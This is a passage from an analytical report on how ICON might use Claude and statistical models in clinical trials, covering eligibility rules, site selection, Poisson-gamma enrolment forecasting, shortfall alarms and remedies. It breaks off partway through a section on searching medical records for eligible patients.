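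Suppose the kidney protocol has ten eligibility rules and each independently excludes 10% of patients. The share who pass all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the sponsor drops two rules, 43% pass, which makes the eligible pool about 23% larger. To find 900 eligible people, the sites would then have to consider about 2,090 patients instead of 2,580. If enrolment speeds up in proportion, it would take a little under 15 months instead of the 18 allowed.

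Real rules overlap, which can greatly change the effect of dropping two of the ten, even when each rule alone still excludes 10% of patients. If all ten exclude the same 10%, dropping two gains nothing, because 90% of patients are eligible either way. If no patient fails more than one rule, the ten together exclude everybody, and dropping two makes 20% eligible.

The software therefore has to apply all the rules to each patient's record and count the patients who fail only the rule in question. With ten independent rules, that is 3.9% of patients for each rule. Shortening the list of rules is a poor substitute for this count. Applied Clinical Trials (June 2026) reported almost no correlation between the number of eligibility criteria and failure in companies' phase III trials.

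Trial Pathfinder, a 2021 project, used patient data to test what would happen if cancer trials relaxed common exclusions. According to Ro and Abbasi-Asl, this did not worsen the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths or other events occur in two treatment groups. They also cite a lung cancer analysis in which looser rules on kidney function and brain metastases increased enrolment by 25% without shortening median survival. Another proposal raised the share of liver cancer patients who were eligible from 13.1% to 31.7%.

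These results support looser rules in cancer trials, but ICON can't simply repeat the method for a new drug. To simulate a treatment's effect in the excluded patients, researchers need records of similar people who took it. Nobody outside the earlier trials has taken the kidney pill, so hospital records can show how many more people would qualify but not how the pill would affect them.

Some research systems use a language model to fill this gap. In *ClinicalReTrial* (2026), agents delete, modify or add eligibility rules, another model checks the changes against drug and disease databases, and the system then simulates the outcome. This generates options quickly, but when one model checks another's proposal, both may miss the same risk, and a doctor still has to decide whether a rule can be removed.

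### What a dropped rule can cost

The most obvious risk of dropping an exclusion rule is harm to patients. The sponsor excludes people with a recent heart attack because the pill might strain their hearts, and if it does, the extra patients will have more heart attacks. Another rule may keep out people who take a medicine that interacts with the pill. Before dropping either rule, the sponsor needs evidence from earlier trials or the drug's chemistry, because the number of patients gained doesn't show whether the change is safe.

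Dropping a rule can also make the benefit harder to detect. After the sponsor drops two of the ten independent rules, 19% of eligible patients are people the strict rules would have excluded. If the pill does nothing for them, the average benefit falls by 19%. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit, so the sponsor needs about 1,370 people instead of 900 for the same chance of detecting it. Enrolment takes about 22 months, four more than under the strict rules, despite the larger pool.

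If the newcomers benefit as much as everyone else, the sponsor saves more than three months. In this example, the sponsor breaks even if the newcomers get a little under half the usual benefit. A useful simulation would show sponsors this trade-off and let them vary the assumed benefit, because a tool that shows only the larger pool will always make looser rules look better.

Broader eligibility rules also make a trial's results useful for more patients, a benefit the calculation leaves out. After a drug is approved, doctors will prescribe it to patients with heart disease or failing kidneys, and a trial that excluded those patients offers little guidance. As Ro and Abbasi-Asl note, the FDA has encouraged sponsors since 2020 to broaden their criteria and justify each exclusion.

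It is better to loosen an eligibility rule before the trial than during it. When a sponsor changes eligibility partway through, the later patients may differ from the earlier ones. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* calls this a "moving" target population. Statisticians can adjust for it in simple cases, but the average result no longer describes one clearly defined group.

### Language models as drafters and reviewers

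Once the sponsor has chosen its rules, a language model can write them up. Much of the direct evidence concerns old models. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a study in which Markey and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write protocol sections, including endpoints and eligibility criteria. GPT-4 scored above 80% for relevant content and medical terminology but 40% or less for clinical logic and for references. When the researchers let the model retrieve regulatory guidance and data from ClinicalTrials.gov, the two low scores rose to about 80%. Retrieval from a registry can also return the outdated designs that Tang and colleagues warned about, so ICON would have to choose which old trials Claude may consult.

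Invented references are a particular danger in a protocol, which cites earlier studies to justify its doses and endpoints. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders and invented 35 of its 176 citations. The rate was 6% for major depression but 28% and 29% for the two less familiar disorders, which is worrying for trials in rare diseases. Of the 33 invented citations that came with a digital identifier, 21 led to a real but unrelated article, so software that only checks whether the link works would have accepted them. Newer models probably invent fewer references, but a reviewer should still open every reference.

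RECITE is the largest of these tests. In 3,116 cases, Ro and Abbasi-Asl gave models a trial's original eligibility rules and its amendment document and asked them for the revised rules. GPT-4o's version was at least largely equivalent to the real revision in 75% of cases and fully equivalent in 25%. Where the sponsor had made substantial changes, the figures fell to 68% and 19%. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, but its scores agreed with those of ten experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

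A revision that is "largely equivalent" isn't good enough for a protocol, since one wrong threshold can admit patients the sponsor meant to exclude. The task was also easier than ICON's, because the amendment documents set out what the sponsor had decided to change, while ICON wants to identify the problem before anyone has written an amendment.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl also had their system search the literature for advice on loosening rules and match it to registered trials. Of the 44 matches, 18 came from two papers that the researchers later reclassified. Those papers dealt with how doctors score patients' general fitness and did not recommend changing any protocol. The quotations were genuine, so only someone who understood the papers could see that they didn't support the proposed changes.

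Drafts seem to improve when people give more direction. *POET* (2026) reports that models wrote better eligibility criteria when a user first specified the category, such as laboratory values or lifestyle, than when the models chose it themselves. However, POET is designed to add criteria, and in the Tufts data amended protocols already had 16% more criteria than unamended ones. ICON's version should make removing a criterion at least as easy as adding one.

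Models can also review human-written protocols. In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, a researcher compared ChatGPT's answers with the protocol and the registry entry and graded each as accurate, incorrect, partially incorrect or missing from the protocol. ICON could use the same grades in its own tests. The "missing" grade is especially valuable to a sponsor, because if the model finds a gap in a draft, the sponsor can fill it before the ethics committees approve the protocol.

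## Choosing trial sites and opening them

With the protocol settled, ICON has to find 120 hospitals for the kidney trial. Its planners first choose countries with enough patients, a regulator that decides in reasonable time and a standard treatment that fits the trial's design. In each country they list candidate hospitals, then gather each one's record in earlier trials and an estimate of how many suitable patients it treats. They send the more promising hospitals a feasibility questionnaire about their patients, staff, equipment and other trials. They then rank the hospitals, and the best ones go on to contracts, approvals and activation, when a site may start to enrol patients.

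*PyTrial* (2023), a collection of machine-learning tools for trials, treats site selection as a ranking problem in which the top sites should together recruit a large and diverse group of patients. How soon a site opens also matters. In an 18-month enrolment period, a hospital that opens after three months and recruits one patient every two months enrols seven or eight people. A hospital that opens after eight months has to recruit 50% faster to enrol as many.

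### Why many sites recruit too few patients

Half of sites under-enrol, according to the Tufts group's 2013 summary of trials from 2008–2010. About 11% recruit nobody, according to *One Search*, ICON's product page for its site-selection tool. ICON gives no source or date for that figure, which may be as old as the Tufts data.

In the kidney trial, 11% would be 13 of the 120 hospitals. If the plan was based on all 120 recruiting at the same pace, the other 107 would need about 20 months instead of 18. The sponsor would still have paid for a contract, an ethics review and staff training at each of the 13.

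Planners often ask investigators, the doctors who lead a trial at each site, how many patients they can recruit. The HHS Office of Inspector General heard that some inflate the number to win the contract. Others overestimate without meaning to. For example, a kidney specialist who treats 60 people with the disease may think 20 is a cautious promise. If 35% of the 60 pass the eligibility rules, as in the earlier example with ten rules, 21 qualify, and if a third of those agree to join, the hospital enrols seven.

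Planners make the problem worse by favouring sites that predict higher enrolment. If two hospitals will each enrol eight patients, but one predicts five and the other predicts 11, planners will prefer the second. The chosen sites' estimates are therefore too high on average, even when investigators' estimates are correct on average across all the sites considered.

Statistical forecasts often have the same weakness. *A Machine Learning Approach for Recruitment Prediction in Clinical Trial Design* (Liu, Allen and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which 11 of 13 papers described methods that needed investigators' own estimates to forecast enrolment at the design stage.

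### What OneSearch and OnePlan do today

OneSearch scores each site on enrolment, start-up speed and quality. Staff can filter the list, view sites on a map and propose investigators. Reviewers in each country add local knowledge.

ICON's *How human-enabled AI is creating a new map for navigating site selection* (2024) describes the ranking method. The software maps the links between investigators, hospitals, sponsors and past studies. It weights "connectedness" heavily because ICON found that the best investigators have many high-quality connections. ICON's specialists also specify for the software which protocol details matter.

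OneSearch then sorts sites into four tiers. Sites in tiers 1 and 2 have enough data to show that they are likely to enrol the patients. Tiers 3 and 4 include both sites with discouraging data and sites with too little data to judge, so a hospital that has never run a trial can be grouped with one that failed in five kidney trials. ICON's analysts look for sites with unproven potential in tier 3 and consider what support they would need, but ICON describes no such review for tier 4.

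All of this was in place two years before the Anthropic agreement. In AllMind AI's transcript of the July 2026 call, Balfe described OneSearch as "predictive models" that ICON was upgrading. ICON has revealed much less about OnePlan and didn't explain in its July announcement what the tool calculates.

ICON credits OneSearch with halving the number of non-enrolling sites and cutting the median time to identify sites by 53%. In the kidney trial, halving the 13 non-enrolling sites would recover about one of the two lost months. ICON also reports that studies are 25% more likely to enrol their first patient on schedule. It hasn't published the starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 60% to 75%. These are a vendor's own results, and ICON does not state how many trials they cover or what it compared them with.

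### How well software predicts a site's enrolment

A more detailed test comes from Medidata, though it is also a vendor. Liu and colleagues used its records of 7,542 trials, which enrolled about 1.2 million patients. None of their models was a language model.

The researchers used models to predict how many patients each site would enrol each month, based on the disease, the country, the time since the site had opened and its record in earlier trials. If a site had no record in a disease, they filled the gap with an average from similar trials. They trained the models on three-quarters of the trials, then added up the monthly predictions for each remaining trial and compared the total with actual enrolment. The table shows the average error in patients per trial at three points.

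| Method | Half of patients enrolled | 90% enrolled | All enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's past enrolment rate | 63 | 104 | 120 |
| Model predicting one constant rate per site | 51 | 93 | 98 |
| Model predicting each month separately | 38 | 61 | 64 |

The average trial in the data had about 160 patients. Even the best model's typical error was 40% of that number, compared with 75% for past enrolment rates, the more common method.

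This is good evidence that past rates alone are a poor guide, but it doesn't show that software can pick the right hospitals, because errors at individual sites can cancel out in a trial's total. The constant-rate model was actually more accurate for a single site in a single month. The five most influential inputs to the monthly model concerned the disease, the country and the timing of enrolment, none of which helps a planner choose between two hospitals in the same city.

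Liu and colleagues also split the trials at random into training and test sets, so their models could learn from trials newer than the ones they were tested on. ICON should test OneSearch on trials that began after its training data ends, and check whether highly ranked hospitals recruited more patients than lower-ranked ones in the same trial.

*FRAMM* (2023) tested rankings more directly by having models choose five sites from 20 candidates. An earlier model, Doctor2Vec, beat versions of FRAMM trained on the same set of fewer than 5,000 trials with complete data. The full version of FRAMM did best because it could also learn from trials with missing data. This result is encouraging for ICON, whose records are extensive and surely have gaps, but FRAMM isn't a language model either.

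### What Claude could add

The direct evidence on language models is discouraging but old. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that models predicted whether a trial would finish or stop early with a balanced accuracy of about 50–55%, when guessing scores 50%. The test included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and Claude is now far more capable. However, a protocol contains little about how busy the participating hospitals will be, which limits how well even a better model can predict from the same text.

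Claude would probably be more useful for reading the documents that scoring models don't use. A hospital may score low because it enrolled no new patients for four months, while a monitor's visit report shows that its only research nurse had left and that it has since hired two. Claude could find that passage and point out that the hospital has fixed the problem behind its low score. It could also compare hospitals' questionnaire answers with their past results and flag a hospital that promises 20 patients after enrolling three in each of its last two kidney trials.

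Claude could also explain the ranking in plain language, which would help a planner who has to defend it to the sponsor. But a language model can write a convincing explanation unrelated to how OneSearch calculated the score. ICON should have Claude work from the score's actual components, and can test the explanations by changing one component at a time. If Claude attributes a hospital's high rank to fast contracting, the rank should fall when ICON enters a slow contracting time. ICON has published no test of Claude in either tool.

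### How a ranking can miss good sites

A hospital's enrollment record reflects the protocols of its earlier trials. One that enrolled 20 people under loose eligibility rules may find only a few for a protocol that excludes anyone with a recent heart attack. Luck matters too. Sites in the Medidata data enrolled an average of only four or five patients per trial, so one of two equally good hospitals can easily enroll twice as many patients as the other by chance. Claude could reduce the first problem by comparing old and new eligibility rules and warning planners when a record comes from a trial that was much easier to enroll.

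A high ranking can also bring a hospital too many trials. If several CROs rank hospitals on similar data, their trials will go to the same places and compete for patients and nurses. Balfe told analysts that many sites, particularly major academic institutions, are "saturated with requests". Liu and colleagues had no data on competing trials nearby. At the hospital with 21 eligible kidney patients, a rival trial that took half of them would cut ICON's likely enrolment from seven to three or four. Claude could search ClinicalTrials.gov for competing trials before ICON chose the site.

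New hospitals rank low because they have run few trials, and the low rank keeps them from running more. OneSearch's emphasis on connections probably makes this worse. ICON tries to compensate by grouping unfamiliar sites with similar ones that have good records and assuming they will perform alike. That helps a new clinic that resembles a successful one, but not a rural hospital unlike any in the data.

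ICON can't easily discover these mistakes, because it gets no enrolment figures from the hospitals it rejects. It could reserve some places for newcomers. If ten of the 120 hospitals were new and recruited at half the usual rate, the kidney trial would fall about 38 patients short, or 4%, but ICON would have evidence about ten more hospitals.

Passing over new hospitals can also exclude the patients who live near them. ICON uses census and insurance claims data in OneSearch to find investigators who are more likely to enrol under-represented groups, but none of the results on its product page show whether this works. *FRAMM* and *Clinical trial site matching with improved diversity using fair policy learning* (2022) instead include diversity in the model's training objective, and FRAMM has a setting for how much weight diversity gets against total enrolment. The 2022 paper also argues that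 researchers need to evaluate treatments in different groups because standard measures of severity may not match how ill patients really are.

### Contracts and approvals

Once ICON has chosen a hospital, the two negotiate the price of each visit and procedure, who pays if the drug injures a patient, and who may publish the results. These negotiations ranked first on CenterWatch's 2005 list of delays. In December 2025, ICON reported that start-up delays were increasing, based on a survey of just over 100 investigators and senior site staff, though it sells services meant to reduce them.

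ICON's *Meet Orbis* describes agents that Orbis already has for this work. The Contract Generation agent copies the agreed wording and tracked changes from a negotiated master contract into a template for each country. ICON says the agent can produce up to 60 of these templates in minutes instead of days. ICON's lawyers then check and finalise them.

The kidney trial needs only a dozen, and the agent would save a few days at the start of negotiations that can last months. Copying also spreads errors. If the agent's template for a country limits the sponsor's liability where the law forbids it, ICON may send the faulty clause to ten hospitals before one objects. A template therefore needs a more careful review than a single contract.

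SmartDraft, which will use Claude, drafts the contracts with individual sites. Enterprise Ireland's *ICON portfolio of AI tools drives clinical trial efficiencies* describes what is probably the same tool, which uses ICON's past contracts to produce a nearly final draft. Drafting from past contracts could save more time than the country templates, because a hospital that disputed a clause in its last contract will probably dispute it again, and ICON can start from the wording that settled the dispute. ICON's figures for the time saved range from 10% (Edgeman, in October) to 30% (Balfe, in July).

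Another agent, Contract Insights, helps staff review existing contracts and see what has changed. It could be useful after a protocol amendment. If the sponsor adds a blood test, for example, ICON has to find every hospital budget that needs a new price.

Even when documents are drafted faster, a trial site must wait for the hospital's lawyers to reply and the ethics committee to meet. Liu and colleagues noted that a site's opening date depends heavily on national regulations and on the sponsor's schedule for opening sites. Claude could check an application for missing documents and so avoid a round of questions, but the committee would still need time to review it.

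### Connecting ICON to the sites' own systems

Even after approval, hospital staff need training and access to the trial's software. In a 2023 survey of more than 500 sites, reported in the Journal for Clinical Studies, 55% named setting up and training on sponsors' technology as their greatest start-up burden. Nearly 70% had six or more logins per study. The survey came from Advarra, an American company that sells software to solve this problem and also runs ethics reviews of trials.

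ICON announced a partnership with Advarra on 24 March 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Icon, Advarra partnership aims to optimize trials, expand access*. They will connect ICON's technology to the Advarra systems that hospitals use to manage trial visits, documents and patient data. Hospital staff will get study information and training materials in software they already use, and ICON will see enrolment in real time. ICON and Advarra say more than 50,000 investigators use these systems.

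Advarra's data may help site selection more than the connection does. Advarra will give ICON information from its ethics reviews and trial systems about sites' capacity, working practices and past performance. A questionnaire shows only what an investigator expects, but Advarra's systems may show how many trials the hospital's nurses are already running, which would help fill the gap on competing trials.

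The partnership also creates a possible conflict of interest, which the companies did not address in their announcement. Advarra's ethics board, which exists to protect patients, may have to review trials run by its parent company's commercial partner. Independent boards already face this conflict because companies pay them to review their trials, but a partnership of this size makes it more serious.

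Advarra is most widely used where trials are already concentrated. Its customers include 90 of the top 125 academic medical centres, many of which are presumably among the saturated sites that Balfe described. ICON and Advarra also plan to equip hospitals that are new to research, which ICON expects to bring in more patients and make trials more representative. They have not announced how many hospitals or when. Software would remove one obstacle, but these hospitals would still need a research nurse and an investigator with time for the trial.

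## Forecasting enrolment and spotting a shortfall

Once the kidney trial's hospitals start recruiting, ICON has to notice quickly if they enrol too few patients. It has promised "real-time detection of enrolment risks" in Orbis but has not published a method or the level of risk that would trigger a warning. Any such system needs a forecast, current counts from every site, a rule for when to raise an alarm and people who can decide how to respond.

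Forecasting enrolment and spotting a shortfall do not require AI. *The effectiveness of generalist (GIT-PD) versus specialist treatment (MBT/ST)*, the protocol of a trial in severe personality disorder, provides for a monthly forecast for each site, continuous checks and corrective action that varies by site.

Enrolment counts are hard to interpret without the date each site opened. In the kidney trial, 110 patients had enrolled after six months, when the plan called for 200. The plan assumed that a site recruits 0.42 patients a month, so 200 patients would take 480 site-months (a site-month is one site open for one month). If late contracts left ICON with only 264 site-months, the sites are recruiting at the planned rate and ICON should work on the contracts. If the sites have had all 480, they are recruiting at 55% of the planned rate, and faster contracts won't solve the problem.

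### The Poisson-gamma model

The simplest forecast multiplies the number of sites by the expected enrolment rate per site and the time available. It gives a single figure, without showing how likely the trial is to reach it. Many trial teams still work this way. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* (Marks, Walters and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 69 British and European trial statisticians in which only 10% used a statistical model.

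The best-known model comes from Anisimov and Fedorov (2007), in *Modelling, prediction and adaptive adjustment of recruitment in multicentre trials*. In this model, patients arrive at random at each site, at a constant average rate specific to that site, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The rates vary across sites according to a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*, which allows for many slow sites and a few very fast ones. The average site recruits *a/b* patients a month, and for a given average, a smaller *a* means bigger differences between sites.

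For *N* sites that are all open for *t* months, the model gives:

- mean enrolment = *Nat/b*
- variance = *N*(*at/b* + *at²/b²*)

In a trial with 100 sites, *a* = 1.25, *b* = 2.5 and 12 months to enrol, the average site recruits 0.5 patients a month, so the mean total is 600. The variance is 600 + 2,880 = 3,480, which gives a standard deviation of about 59. The first term comes from the random arrival of patients, and the second term comes from not knowing which sites will recruit quickly. If all sites recruited at the same rate, the standard deviation would be about 24.

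A sponsor that needs 600 patients would therefore miss the target about half the time, even though the plan looks right on paper. It needs about 114 sites for a 90% chance of reaching the target. *Using Mixed Poisson Models in Patient Recruitment in Multicentre Clinical Trials* (Anisimov, 2008) sets out this calculation, which finds the fewest sites needed for a chosen chance of finishing on time.

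The model also predicts the share of sites that will recruit nobody, which is (*b*/(*b* + *t*)) to the power *a*. In this example it is 11%, which matches the figure on ICON's product page. However, Liu and colleagues found in Medidata's records that an average of 23% of a trial's sites enrolled nobody. Matching that share at the same average rate requires lowering *a* to about 0.6, which raises the standard deviation to about 80 and the number of sites the sponsor needs from 114 to 119. ICON should estimate *a* from its own trials, because a forecast that assumes too little variation between sites will look more certain than it is.

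*A systematic review of models to predict recruitment to multicentre clinical trials* reports that Anisimov and Fedorov found their model fitted dozens of completed trials from the drug maker GSK, where Anisimov worked, provided that a trial had more than 20 sites. The review also describes nine American veterans' hospital trials from 1975 to 1982 in which recruitment varied over time, whereas the basic model assumes it is constant.

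### Late openings, seasons and failed screening

Sites rarely all open on the first day. If the 100 sites open evenly over the first six months, each is open for an average of nine months in the first year. Mean enrolment falls from 600 to 450, and the chance of reaching 600 on time drops from about half to under 1%. The trial would need about 15 months. The variance formula for staggered openings in Anisimov's 2008 paper leaves out the random arrival of patients. Adding mean enrolment to the variance corrects this, and in this example raises the standard deviation from 42 to 47.

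Marks and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment, without the gamma part, on two multi-site trials run from Sheffield. It lengthened the forecast from 28 to 35.5 months for a fertility trial and from 20 to 28.5 months for a dementia trial. Both new forecasts were too pessimistic. The fertility trial reached its target at most about three months late, and the dementia trial had recruited 480 of its 486 participants after 20 months. This is probably because the researchers calculated the full recruitment rate by dividing the target by the planned duration. That average already included the slow start, so the adjustment counted the late openings twice. ICON can avoid this error by calculating rates from the time each site was open.

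Sites that opened later in these trials also tended to recruit more slowly, so a planner who assumes the average rate for them will overestimate enrolment. Another complication is that sites open in bursts, which statisticians at the drug maker AbbVie modelled in *Enrollment Forecast for Clinical Trials at the Portfolio Planning Phase* (2023). Their model was substantially more accurate than the simple Poisson-gamma model on 25 selected studies.

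Normal seasonal variation in enrolment can look like a shortfall. Rahman, Saif and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian model with seasonal effects for predicting accrual in clinical trials*, studied two trials in severe brain injury, which is more common in summer. The larger trial, BOOST-3, enrolled about 46 patients per quarter in summer and 31 in spring. A manager comparing the two quarters would see enrolment a third lower in spring, although nothing had gone wrong at the sites.

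Adjusting for the seasons made forecasts for BOOST-3 much more accurate. It made forecasts worse for most of HOBIT, a smaller trial that enrolled only five or six patients a quarter, too few to estimate a separate rate for each season. Chronic kidney disease probably varies less by season than head injury does, though holidays may still slow the kidney trial. ICON should add a seasonal adjustment only if past trials in the same disease show a seasonal pattern.

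Some patients also drop out between arriving at a site and enrolling, usually because they fail screening. *Modelling and forecasting patient recruitment in clinical trials with patients' dropout* (2022) adds this loss to the Poisson-gamma model. The simplest version multiplies each site's rate by the share of patients who enrol. If 0.5 patients a month enter screening at each site and a quarter fail, the 100 sites enrol 450 people in a year instead of 600.

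A shortfall alarm should also take account of patients still in screening. In *Adaptive stopping and forecasting of screening, rescreening and randomisation*, Anisimov and Henderson (2026) simulated a trial with a target of 100 patients. On day 123 it had enrolled 88, with another 19 in screening. An alarm based on enrolled patients alone would show a shortfall of 12, but the trial had a 99% chance of reaching its target even if nobody else entered screening, and it finished with 105 patients.

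### Turning a forecast into an alarm

As patients enrol, the model updates its estimate for each site. If a site has recruited *k* patients in *t* months, its expected rate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*). In the 100-site example, the estimate for a site with no patients after four months falls from 0.5 patients a month to 1.25/6.5, or about 0.19. It stays above zero because even a site with an average rate has a 14% chance of recruiting nobody in four months. The estimate for a site that recruited six patients in that time is 1.1 a month, lower than its observed rate of 1.5, since some of its success was probably luck.

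Adding up the revised rates gives a new forecast for the whole trial. The table shows where the trial stands at month six, assuming all 100 sites opened at the start and the target is 600 participants by month 12.

| Enrolled by month six | Chance of 600 by month 12 | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 315 | 87% | 11.5 months |
| 300 | 50% | 12.0 months |
| 285 | 13% | 12.5 months |
| 270 | 1% | 13.1 months |

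A shortfall of 15 patients at the halfway point makes a late finish very likely, but the expected delay is only about two weeks. An alarm that shows only the probability of finishing late will make small delays look like emergencies, so ICON's software should also show the expected delay.

*Patient Recruitment*, a program from the statistics software maker JMP, already uses the model to flag a likely shortfall. The user enters how long new sites take to open and sets two thresholds for the probability of meeting the target date. The program starts adding sites to the forecast when the probability falls below the lower threshold and stops when it reaches the higher one. Letting the trial team choose the threshold is sensible, because the right one depends on the costs of a delay and of the remedy.

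Small reporting delays can set off such an alarm. At 50 patients a month, 15 patients is nine days of enrolment. If hospitals enter new patients nine days late, a trial that is exactly on plan appears to have a 13% chance of finishing on time. This is a good argument for real-time data, which ICON expects to get from its connection to Advarra's systems.

Alarms for single sites are much less reliable because each site recruits so few patients. In the example, about 30 of the 100 sites will have no patients after four months. Only 11 of them will still have none at month 12, so flagging every empty site at month four would include 19 that later recruit someone. If monitors have to investigate all 30, they may start to ignore the warnings. It would be better to rank the sites by how many patients the trial is likely to gain from fixing each one.

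Early results can mislead in both directions. In Marks and colleagues' trials, the fertility study missed its pilot target but reached its overall target, while a telephone friendship study did the opposite.

A forecast can also miss a real shortfall. *Interim recruitment prediction for multi-centre clinical trials* (2019) points out that a site may start fast because its doctors already know suitable patients, then slow down once those patients are enrolled. The basic model assumes constant rates, so it will predict that the fast start will continue.

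*Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model* (Anisimov and Oliver, 2024) shows how badly enrolment forecasts can miss when sites' recruitment rates decline. The researchers simulated a trial in which 200 sites had 400 days to enrol 1,000 patients and their rates fell steadily. On day 200, the basic model predicted that enrolment would finish on day 269, or day 287 if it used only the latest 60 days of data. Both forecasts put the chance of finishing within 400 days at 100%. Enrolment finished on day 384. When given the true shape of the decline, the model predicted day 391 and put the chance of finishing within 400 days at only 65%.

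Nobody knows the true shape in a real trial, so ICON would have to estimate it from past trials and test regularly for a slowdown. Small declines are hard to detect. Anisimov and Oliver compared two 90-day periods at sites that each recruited 1.2 patients a month, using a test with a 10% false alarm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline, they needed 9 sites if the rate halved and 249 if it fell by a tenth. At 0.5 patients a month, 100 sites would be enough to detect a fall of about a quarter.

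A forecast for the whole trial can also hide a shortfall in one group of patients. *Prediction and monitoring of accrual and rate of underrepresented biomedical research group* applied a forecasting model to past data from Quit2Live, a completed trial. At month 18, the model gave the trial only about a 5% chance of enrolling enough people from under-represented groups. The trial's staff had noticed the low number without a forecast and tried to recruit more people from these groups. Enrolment from these groups rose by 20% over the next six months. An alarm in Orbis is therefore useful only if it warns staff before they would notice a shortfall themselves.

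### Choosing a remedy

Suppose the 100-site trial has 285 patients at month six. Without any action, it should have about 574 by month 12. The table compares how many patients different remedies would add by then, assuming the support for existing sites works immediately.

| Remedy started at month six | Expected extra patients by month 12 |
|---|---|
| Open 38 new sites, ready after three months | 57 |
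| Open 38 new sites, ready after five months | 19 |
| Double recruitment at the 22 or so sites with no patients | 19 |
| Raise those sites to the average rate of 0.5 a month | 47 |
| Raise recruitment at all other sites by 10% | 27 |
| Amend the eligibility rules, effective after 260 days | 0 |

Adding sites makes up a shortfall only if they open quickly. If start-up takes three months, the sponsor needs about 38 new sites for a 90% chance of meeting the date. That number rises to about 112 if start-up takes five months, which is more sites than the sponsor started with. Fourteen extra sites at the start would have given the original plan the same 90% chance. Around 14 of the 38 new sites would recruit nobody in the three months they had left, although the sponsor would have paid to open them.

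The 38 sites would bring the expected finish forward by about a month. If a month's delay costs at most $14 million, as estimated earlier, the sites are worth opening only if each costs less than about $370,000 in total. If the apparent shortfall was a reporting delay, the sponsor pays for the sites and may end up with more patients than it needs. Checking the counts first would be sensible, since it takes days and costs very little.

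Supporting weak sites is a poor remedy if ICON doesn't know why they are weak. Sites with no patients after six months are each expected to enrol only 0.15 patients a month, so doubling that rate would add fewer patients than a 10% improvement at all the other sites. The gain is much larger if ICON can fix a specific problem. For example, a hospital that lost its research nurse may return to a normal rate when it hires another. Support won't increase enrolment at a hospital with no suitable patients.

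An amendment can increase recruitment at every site, but it usually comes too late. The last ethics approval takes an average of 260 days, so a change requested at month six takes full effect in month 15. The kidney trial has 18 months to enrol, which leaves about three and a half months in which it could benefit. If looser rules made recruitment 23% faster, as in the earlier example, the trial would gain about 40 patients at its planned pace. Sites that get approval sooner would add some more. The amendment could also change who takes part and how well the trial can detect a benefit, so sponsors have reason to try the other remedies first.

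A sponsor with no urgent deadline may prefer to accept the expected delay of about 16 days rather than open dozens of sites.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Forecasts made before a trial starts are still poor. In *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates*, Do, Masquelier and colleagues (2025) built a model at Pfizer that uses a trial's description to predict the parameters of a Poisson-gamma process. They tested it on 174 phase II and III trials that lasted between 6 and 36 months. Its forecasts of duration were wrong by 7.5 months on average, compared with 10.6 months for the older method of fitting the parameters to similar past trials. Only 32% of its forecasts came within three months of the real duration, twice the share for the older method.

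Do and colleagues also predicted how many patients each of 1,000 trials would enrol. Their best model was off by an average of 52 patients, compared with 71 for the sponsors' own targets. A version that gave ranges made them too narrow, and its 90% ranges contained the true number only 79% of the time. In an alarm system, such ranges would cause extra false alarms because ordinary variation would look like a problem.

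These errors are a good reason to update forecasts during a trial, when the sites' own counts can replace much of the guesswork. According to Anisimov, errors in estimating *a* and *b* hardly affect the prediction once a trial is more than halfway through its enrolment period. This holds only if rates stay constant. A warning at the halfway point also leaves little time to open new sites, so ICON's software has to be accurate in the first few months, when it has the least data.

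### What Claude should and shouldn't do

A statistical model should make the forecast. Its formulas run in milliseconds, give the same answer every time and can be checked by hand. In the Pfizer study, the researchers also trained a language model, Llama 2, to predict enrolment directly from the trial's text. It performed worst of all the methods, with an average error of 111 patients. Claude is far more capable than Llama 2, a small model from 2023, but there is no reason to have even a very capable model estimate a probability that a short program can calculate. Claude could run that program and explain the result to a trial manager.

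Claude is better suited to finding the cause of a shortfall. As in site selection, it could read the monitoring reports, emails and notes about why patients failed screening. Across the kidney trial's 120 hospitals, it might find that eight had lost a nurse, five had started a competing trial and twenty were turning patients away because of the same eligibility rule. Each cause needs a different remedy. ICON's Meridian agents already work with the staff who monitor sites, so they could be well placed to provide such reports.

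Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe a similar system. The researchers come from AstraZeneca, the chipmaker Nvidia, the University of California, Irvine, and IQVIA, a CRO that competes with ICON. Their agent combines enrolment counts with opening dates, screening failures, site capacity and competing trials, then suggests a cause and a remedy, which a person has to approve. They rate its risk as "high" on their own scale, partly because a wrong or late intervention can have lasting effects. However, the rating drops to "moderate" if they change the scale's weights.

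One failure they warn about is an agent that correctly detects a shortfall but attributes it to the sites when the eligibility rules are the cause. In the kidney trial, ICON might then spend months training nurses at hospitals that have almost no eligible patients. Screening and enrolment counts can help catch this mistake. The rules are probably the problem at a hospital that screened 20 people and enrolled one, while a hospital that screened only one person is more likely to lack staff or suitable patients. Claude should have to cite the passage that supports its explanation, and the software should flag any explanation that the screening numbers contradict.

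Burugupalli and colleagues propose testing such an agent on past data in time order, measuring false and missed alarms, and checking whether it names the right cause and gives the same answer when rerun. They have published no results for these tests. ICON could run them on its finished trials by giving Claude only the records that existed at month three, then month four and so on. To score the explanations, ICON would need trials in which staff later established why enrolment had slowed, and it would have to hide those findings from Claude.

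## Finding eligible patients in medical records

A hospital can miss its enrolment target even when it treats enough eligible patients, because its staff haven't found them. Researchers have tested language models more directly on searching medical records for these patients than on any other enrolment task. This search is not one of the four capabilities that ICON announced. Hospitals hold the records, so ICON would need each hospital's agreement to search them with Claude. ICON's *EngageAI* analyses customer feedback and doesn't look for patients.

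### How the search works

At one of the kidney trial's hospitals, a search would run roughly like this:

1. A database query narrows the list using diagnosis codes, age and laboratory results.
2. Software splits the eligibility rules into single criteria. A rule against recent heart attacks and certain medicines becomes two separate questions.
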